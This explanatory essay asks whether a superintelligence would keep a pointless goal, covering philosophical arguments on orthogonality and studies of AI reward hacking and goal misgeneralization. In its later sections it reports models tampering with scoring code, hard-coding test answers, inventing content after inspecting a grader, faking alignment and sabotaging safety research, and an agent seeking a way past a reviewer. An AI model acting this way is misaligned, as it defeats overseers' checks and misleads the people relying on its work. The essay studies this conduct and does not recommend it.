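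Some internalists also have an explanation for people who seem to know what is right but don't care. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such a person may be using "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean only what other people call wrong. If so, a machine could predict every verdict of every moral philosopher without making a moral judgment of its own. Internalism would then be true, but the machine would still have no motive to change. Häggström's example is a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering, and respond "so what".

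*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* treats Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" as a strong argument about a machine's final goal but a weak one about how the machine pursues that goal. For example, a machine that has to work with people for years might do better if it keeps its promises. This could make it less dangerous for a while, but if it keeps promises only as a means to its goal, it has no reason to keep them once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

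Even someone who finds moral realism plausible may get little reassurance from it. When David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, about 56% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, but only about 35% favored internalism. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 60% chance that an objective morality exists, an 80% chance that a superintelligence could learn it if so, and a 30% chance that this knowledge would then control what it does. The chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 14%. If that person would otherwise put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, their estimate falls to about 8.6%, and only if the true morality would always protect us.

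A machine that dropped a pointless goal and adopted the true morality might still kill us. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure minus suffering. A machine following it would have a strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that measure, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested that if we could choose the machine's values, we might keep the Milky Way for people and animals and let it convert almost everything else, but a machine already committed to maximizing pleasure would have no reason to leave us the galaxy.

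### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

A goal could also be irrational even if there are no moral facts. Miles argued that a final goal can't be stupid because there is nothing to judge it against. Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what he will feel on future Tuesdays challenges that claim.

The man knows that agony on Tuesday will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will be the one who feels it, so his indifference doesn't rest on a factual mistake. Parfit still thought it was irrational, because the name of the day gives him no reason to discount the pain. If Parfit was right, we can criticize some basic concerns as failures of reason. A critic could then say that being a piece of bent wire is also no reason to want something, so a fully rational machine would stop wanting paperclips.

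Hume's followers answer that we can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but that a basic want can't itself be irrational. Hume said it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. On this view, Parfit's man is bizarre and unlucky but not irrational.

That sounds hard to believe, but Humeans can explain part of what seems wrong with him. On Monday he would pay a dollar to swap Wednesday's ache for agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday, when he cares about his pain again, he would pay a thousand dollars to swap back. He would end up with the same ache and $1,001 less, and someone could do this to him every week. He wants money on every day of the week, so he loses by his own standards. So we can criticize him because his changing wants lose him money, without saying that anything is worth wanting for its own sake. The philosopher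 Sharon Street argued in 2009 that a perfectly consistent version of him would be eccentric but wouldn't be making a mistake.

A paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem, because it wants paperclips just as much on Tuesday as on Monday. If it also considered paperclips made on Tuesdays worthless, that preference would be as arbitrary as the man's indifference, but nobody could exploit it in the same way as long as the maximizer held it on Tuesdays too. Becoming more consistent would therefore correct neither preference. To call the maximizer irrational, we need Parfit's stronger claim that some things give us reasons to care about them whatever we want.

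Many people find that claim hard to deny once they picture the man's Tuesday. But if Parfit was right, his example shows that a person can be irrational in this sense and still think clearly about everything else, and the same could be true of a machine. The example is also about the man's own pain. A machine that accepted Parfit's point would care about its own suffering equally on every day, if it could suffer at all, but it would need a further argument to care about ours. Parfit did argue that the boundary between oneself and others matters less than we suppose, but that argument is much more controversial than his point about Tuesdays.

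### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the argument that AI could wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it has to mean general intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

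AlphaZero illustrates why Müller and Cannon think the first premise needs general intelligence. It plays chess better than any person but threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. To be dangerous, a game-playing program would have to realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who decides which battles matter and may give one up to win the war.

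They argue that a machine that can step back from the game like this should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth having. They imagine a vastly improved version of DeepMind's AlphaGo. In the usual warnings, such a machine can conclude that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances of winning. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine could reach those conclusions but could not conclude that winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, the paper's co-author presented the argument to readers of LessWrong, where many people take the risk seriously, and invited them to find mistakes in it.

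Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and that the line isn't arbitrary. He distinguishes the ability to consider a statement from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider any statement we can, but its greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, which is false. Whether it would accept that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false. If it refers to an objective morality, the argument again depends on the three claims in the tall order.

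Müller and Cannon also ask what would stop a machine from reflecting on its goals and changing them, since people sometimes do. Häggström accepts that a machine could reflect, but says that a paperclip maximizer would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. So, like the stamp collector, it would usually keep the goal it had.

He allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. The captor threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across if the maximizer refuses, and promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer would rewrite its goal for the sake of the paperclips, without any moral insight.

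I think Häggström wins on whether the argument is valid.

The general in Müller and Cannon's comparison looks at the whole battlefield in order to win the war, and she can do that well without asking whether the war is just. A machine could likewise consider everything that affects its goal without judging the goal by another standard. But Häggström admits that his defense is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The comparison with people also has some force, because people often revise their aims when those aims conflict. Häggström attributes this to confusion that a superintelligence wouldn't share, but a machine that acquired conflicting aims in training might be more like us than like a paperclip maximizer.

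Müller and Cannon grant that a highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate that position. A machine that reflected on its goals might find those arguments convincing.

### Goals that change with knowledge

Häggström's reply works best for a machine whose beliefs improve as it learns while its separate goal stays the same. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has worked on AI agent theory, doubts that minds divide so neatly into beliefs and goals. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that wanting paperclips needn't handicap a mind. She also rejects the opposite view, that all agents converge on the same final goals as they become more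 intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

One of Taylor's arguments is about ontology, an agent's inventory of what exists. A goal has to refer to something in that inventory, but the inventory can change as the agent learns. Someone who mainly wants to please the gods has a problem if they conclude that there are no gods. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new picture of the world. She suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly the human level of intelligence, but less natural at higher levels.

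This difficulty is real, but it may not be large for a goal about paperclips. Learning that a table is mostly empty space didn't stop people from wanting tables, and a machine that learned better physics could still locate bent wire. It would have to decide some odd cases, such as whether a clip too small to hold paper counts. Those decisions might turn the goal into something the machine's makers would never have predicted, but there is no obvious reason why the new goal would make more sense to us.

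Another of her arguments is mathematical. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ<sub>w</sub> P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

where P(*w*) is the probability it gives to the world being in state *w*, and U(*a*, *w*) is how much it values the result of doing *a* in that state. The choice depends only on the products, so a change in probabilities can cancel out a change in values. In this invented example, two people decide whether to carry an umbrella:

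| | Probability of rain | Value of an umbrella if it rains | Value of free hands if it doesn't | Score for taking it | Score for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 2/3 | 4 | 6 | 2.67 | 2 |

Ann and Ben both take an umbrella. Ben thinks rain is more likely than Ann does but minds it half as much, and we can't tell from their choice whether they differ in their beliefs, their values or both. Taylor argues that if intelligence changes beliefs, and we can't separate beliefs from values by observing behavior, then intelligence probably changes values too.

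Taylor considers this weaker than some of her other arguments. Learning can sometimes reveal the difference. If a long weather record showed Ben that the chance of rain was 1/2, his scores would become 2 for taking the umbrella and 3 for leaving it, so he would leave it, while Ann would still take hers. Taylor anticipates this kind of objection, but doubts that we can generally separate the parts of a mind that change on reflection from the parts that don't.

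She also observes that people who think hard about their values often revise them to be more consistent. For example, people who have studied the question are more likely to think most of us are too cautious about betting. This may be partly because people who study such questions tend to like consistency already.

Taylor says her view doesn't imply that superintelligent machines would be morally good. She compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current, where it is a mistake to ignore the current or to stop steering. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai pointed out that if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which match ours, then getting AI to share our values is as important as ever.

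### Competition between machines

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, predicts more specifically where the changes lead. Its author follows the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that agents come to want things such as resources and greater capability for their own sake, not just as means to other goals. The author grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. But the author denies that we should expect a machine that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay devoted to such a simple goal, picked up by accident in training.

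The argument has roughly four steps:

1. A capable machine's goal is part of its learned picture of the world, so changes to that picture put pressure on the goal.
2. Keeping the goal takes effort. The machine has to go on translating between its best physics and an everyday idea of bent wire, and has to resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips.
3. Rivals that value intelligence and keeping their options open for their own sake don't have these costs.
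4. In a long competition, those rivals win.

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument and compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind knocks it over, and it never rights itself. The paper also argues that the machine falls behind because it spends resources on useless paperclips.

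A clever paperclip maximizer could avoid that disadvantage by making no paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. The 2026 essay accepts that it could do science and gather computing power in the meantime, so the only remaining disadvantage is the effort of keeping the goal intact. The essay doesn't estimate the size of that disadvantage, though the argument depends heavily on it. Suppose two systems start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9.9% because of its awkward goal. The slower system's share of their combined resources would take about 5,000 years to fall from half to 1%.

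The paperclip maximizer might not have to compete for that long, because it could win early and then prevent any rival from appearing. People in this debate call this becoming a singleton. The author calls this the real crux and admits it is possible, but replies that a singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't fully foresee. When a commenter suggested that staying in control might not be so hard, the author cited Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time and then broke up.

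These replies show that a singleton would need to stay intelligent, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake. It could improve itself because that protects the paperclips. The empires are also imperfect comparisons, because they were made up of people who had their own ambitions and who died and had to be replaced. A machine might be able to make reliable copies of itself. If it couldn't, its copies might come to differ and competition would begin again, as the author expects.

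The author also finds it contradictory that a machine could be reflective enough to conquer the world but never notice that its goal was an accident of training. One commenter answered that the machine would notice but not care. People know that evolution gave them many of their values, and they still care about their children. The author argues that competition and the drawbacks of keeping a goal would lead a machine to change it, but neither explains why learning where a goal came from should make anyone give it up.

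The author argues that goals broaden as intelligence grows, citing humans, whose evolved drives for status and exploration have led to rockets and abstract mathematics. The author's examples also include people who ruin their lives over chess. Human goals have spread far beyond survival, but the chess example suggests that an intelligent being can broaden its interests and still devote itself to something others consider pointless.

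Competition may not favor intelligence. One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and suggested that small machines that copy themselves quickly might beat cleverer ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that doesn't bring enough benefit to justify it. The winners might then be machines just clever enough to spread through space and consume whatever they find. Others answered that human intelligence has been well worth the energy it uses. Both sides have a point, since humans dominate the planet but ants also thrive with far less intelligence.

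Several commenters said that the author argues against a view few people hold. They said the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and many researchers who worry about AI already think it is hard to keep a goal stable while a system improves itself. They seem right about the thesis, but the author's forecast still matters to anyone who expects a literal paperclip maximizer. The author also describes evidence that would count against the forecast, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence in complex environments.

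Even if the forecast is correct, people would still be in danger. The author says that a real superintelligence might be completely indifferent to our survival, and thinks that most of the near-term danger comes from less reflective systems with access to money, laboratories or computer networks. A machine that pursued ever more intelligence would need metal, land and energy, just as a paperclip maximizer would. The author hopes that it might create understanding and beauty without us, which would make its goal less pointless but no safer for us.

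## What people and existing AI systems show about pointless goals

No paperclip maximizer exists, so both sides of this dispute compare it with real minds. The closest are people. Their basic drives came from evolution, which selected for passing on genes, but most people don't particularly want to pass on their genes.

### Sweets and contraception

Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who left the most surviving descendants. Liking sweet food helped them, because in the wild sweetness usually meant ripe fruit and therefore energy. Liking sex helped more directly. People who learn this still like both. They eat sweets for the taste, sometimes with artificial sweeteners that supply almost no energy, and they use contraception so they can have sex without having children.

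*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI developers to natural selection, since both select for behavior without choosing the inner structure that produces it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't rely on this method to get an AI that wants exactly what they want.

The human case shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. It also supports the commenter's claim that a machine could notice that its goal was an accident of training and still not care.

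But people also revise their aims when those aims conflict. Someone who learns that they have diabetes may give up sugar for the sake of their health, and someone who learns how farms treat animals may give up meat. We can learn little from this about a machine with a single goal, because hardly any people have only one.

A critic can also point out that contraception isn't pointless, because people use it to have the lives they want, including friendship, music and knowledge. On this view, intelligence turned our crude drives into sensible aims. This fits the claim in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* that goals broaden as intelligence grows.

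Whether a goal seems sensible depends on who is judging. Human aims look sensible to human beings, but by the standard of leaving descendants, a childless physicist has wasted her life. Developers shape an AI as natural selection shaped us. So even if an AI's aims broadened as ours did, its developers might find the new aims as irrelevant to what they wanted as physics is to reproduction.

### How training differs from evolution

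*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that training a model is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. Breeders control the conditions their animals live in. Developers similarly choose the text a model is trained on and design the tasks and scoring used afterward, so they can do a lot to get the model they want.

This comparison is better, and more hopeful because most dogs are friendly to people, but it doesn't remove the problem. Breeders selected border collies for herding sheep, and a collie with no sheep will often try to herd children or bicycles. The dog knows what a bicycle is, but it still has the drive that breeders wanted on a farm, even in a suburb where herding is no use to anyone.

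Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so natural selection couldn't favor those who wanted to spread their genes. It could only favor those who wanted things that went along with spreading them, like food and sex. A language model does have a concept of what its user wants, and training could make it pursue that. But it also has a concept of what a grader will accept, and whenever the grader makes a mistake, a model that aims for the grader's approval scores better than one that aims for what the user wants.

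*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, another online essay, says we no longer need the comparison with evolution. It accepts that arguing from evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but says we now have much more direct evidence about how trained AIs behave in new situations. Similarly, someone who wants to know how many casualties there were in a particular war should use reports from that war, if they exist, rather than the average for wars in general.

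That seems right about AI systems like today's. The comparison with evolution remains useful mainly as proof that an intelligent being can know where a drive came from and keep it, because it is still hard to find an AI system that clearly does this.

### The boat and the coin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players see the goal as finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The developers assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets over and over, just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

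The machine learned to do what its developers rewarded, and nobody had given it any information about finishing the race. Its goal looks senseless because the reward was faulty. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for touching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

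In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent that crosses a level often bumps into the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come just from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Another of Langosco's experiments comes closer to a pointless goal. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. Judging by its behavior, the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake,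 though they had only ever been useful for opening chests.

These faults were easy to correct once the researchers knew about them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents went for the coin wherever it was, even if its position had varied only within the last fifth of the level during training. But the researchers had to realize that the coin's position mattered, and in a more complicated task it is harder to think of every feature that happens to go along with the reward.

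These agents show how training can produce an aim nobody intended. But none of them could think about what it was doing, so they can't show whether a system that understood its situation would keep such an aim.

### Models that know they are cheating

Language models know a good deal about what people mean, which makes their reward hacking more informative. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in 2025 that several recent models cheated on some of its programming and research tasks, for example by tampering with the software that timed or scored their work. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether it had done what the user wanted, it answered that it had not. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* describes a smaller set of tests with similar results. Of the five models tested, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

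An admission like this doesn't prove that the model knew it was cheating at the time. GPT-4o could recognize its own broken rhyme once someone asked about it, and o3 might likewise have noticed its cheating only when METR asked. What models do and write before they cheat is better evidence.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes one such case. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only whether each answer had the right format, and invented a summary of the missing article.

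The researchers built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales assistant is short of its target on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording a sale that doesn't count, such as a colleague's. In another, an assistant that sorts a user's email finds a message recommending a better email assistant. They compared how often the assistant told the user to ignore that message with how often it did so when the message recommended a replacement for a different tool.

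All the leading models in the tests cheated at least some of the time in most of the situations. Grok 4 cheated the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated the least. Telling the models not to exploit a particular weakness, or giving them a way to say they couldn't do the task, reduced the cheating substantially but didn't stop it.

Some of these cases are worse than others. In one, the prompt states that a particular wrong answer will score highest, and a model that picks it may take that to be what the person wants. In the programming tasks, one test requires an incorrect result, and a model could treat the test as the real requirement. The false sale is much harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

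### Whether more capable models cheat more

If greater intelligence stopped pointless behavior, better models should cheat less, but two studies from May 2026 seem to disagree about whether they do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, mainly by using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would take a model from cheating 10% of the time to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the programming situations and 43% in the others.

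Some of the increase may be due to greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance to cheat. But facts that make cheating possible also appeared more often in the later models' written reasoning. One example was that a model could still get a high score without knowing what the task was.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a short one that reads data files to an entire operating system. Each agent could see a set of tests that checked the program's features one at a time. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. The researchers measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests the program passed minus the share of hidden tests it passed. They found that stronger models did better.

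All the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps between their pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. The gap also grew with the size of the job. In the worst cases, it was 21 percentage points for programs that need fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those that need more than 25,000, where an agent passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. One agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

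That agent clearly cheated, but a gap can also mean that an agent tried honestly but failed to make the parts work together. So the smaller gaps of stronger models may mainly reflect better programming skills.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A more capable model has less need to cheat on a task it can do properly, but the training that makes it capable also seems to make it more likely to take an available shortcut, especially on tasks where a program checks the answers. Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither gives reason to think that capability alone will end the problem. In August 2026, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

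### How cheating in training affects other behavior

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained models on programming tasks that were easy to cheat on. The models learned to cheat, but they also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Nobody had trained them to do these other things.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, along with hints about two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests could run, and writing the expected answers into the code. By the end, runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then put the model in unrelated situations. In one, it is a trading assistant that would gain influence if a human colleague were caught breaking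 the rules, which gives it a reason to fabricate evidence. The versions that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall, while those that hadn't showed no such change.

One sentence of context could prevent this. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. Anthropic had found the same, though Jose and Stastny mention another group that saw no measurable benefit with the models it tested. If the effect is real, what the model learned from cheating depended on whether the cheating broke a rule, so it was learning more than just to seek high scores.

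Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the damage in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking is useful because it helps developers find weaknesses. Afterward the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debates. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than versions that had never seen the documents. Runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of bad behavior, while runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

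*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looked for an early warning of harmful answers. At each saved stage of training, it used programming problems to measure how far a model had come to treat a flawed test as its target. This measure accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and it began to rise about 45 training steps before the rate of those answers did. This doesn't show that one caused the other, but developers could still use such a measure to decide when to pause training and inspect the model.

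### Training that gives developers what they want

Studies of cheating are designed to elicit it, so they provide little evidence of how models usually behave. A chatbot asked to translate a letter nearly always translates it rather than trying to game a score. Training makes chatbots follow instructions well enough that hundreds of millions of people rely on them, which would be surprising if training instilled aims more or less at random.

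Developers can also correct many faults when they can measure them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes giving this work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents proposed ways to retrain small open models, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and built on what had worked. They couldn't copy the behavior of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

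The researchers measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered. If a model was honest in 40% of cases before retraining and 88% afterward, it had covered 48 of the 60 points available, or 80%. They combined several tests for each fault in such a way that a method got no credit if it failed to improve any one of them. The agents made progress on all ten faults they worked on:

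| Fault | What the model does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently by demographic group | 60% |
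| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from dozens or hundreds of attempts. But the best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and on larger models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an automated system could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

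Chen and colleagues also tried this on a commercial model. They took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training, and had the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 improve it. With about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score across the ten faults. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released version, leaving more than a quarter of it.

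This is strong evidence that training can give a model the aims its developers want, but it has limits that the researchers acknowledge. Their method needs a test for each fault, so it can't correct a fault that nobody has noticed. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that produced the cheating.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents doing the repairs also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. A few tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. One noted that its training data did exactly what one of the tests did, then wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". That agent evidently knew what the rule was for and looked for a way around it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from attempts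 that involved cheating.

### Why none of this is a direct test

Some AI models know what people meant and still do something else. This refutes the simplest version of the objection, that a machine clever enough to understand its instructions would do what people meant by them. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on this evidence, but it would be much less believable if no model ever behaved this way.

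However, reward hacking isn't the same as having a pointless final goal. It usually ends when the task does. It could be a habit that appears whenever a program checks the answers, like a student memorizing what will be on the exam, without the model valuing high scores for their own sake. Experiments on consistent preferences don't settle whether models have such a goal either, since what models say they prefer can change with the wording of the question. The success of retraining also suggests that the aims of current models, whatever they are, aren't firmly fixed.

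The closest thing to evidence about reflection is how models behave when they think for longer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much reasoning models did before acting. Every model cheated more with a lot of reasoning than with a little, though for half of them the difference could have been chance. The two Claude models were a partial exception, since they cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting. Some reasoning may have reduced their cheating, but more didn't reduce it further. However, the models were mostly thinking about how to do the task, and nobody had asked them to consider whether a high score was worth wanting.

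The experiments also have weaknesses as evidence about systems in ordinary use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence for both reward hacking and wrongly learned goals as only "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The tests were often too artificial to show what a system would do in the real world. Several of the reviewers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for more caution about AI, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down.

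A direct test would need a system with a goal that people agree is pointless, enough intelligence to ask whether the goal is worth having, and the means to change it. The agent that hoarded keys had something like a pointless goal but couldn't ask whether it was worth having. Language models can discuss that question fluently, but nobody has shown that one has a lasting goal of this kind. Uuk and colleagues point out that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, since it would mean letting a capable system act on a bad goal.

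Researchers could start with a harmless goal. They might train a capable model to include river names in everything it writes, tell it how it acquired this goal, and let it choose the examples for its next round of training. If it kept choosing examples full of river names, that would be some evidence that a mind can understand that its goal is an accident and still protect it. If it chose examples without them, the researchers would have to find out whether it did so because the goal was pointless or because its earlier training had rewarded it more for being useful.
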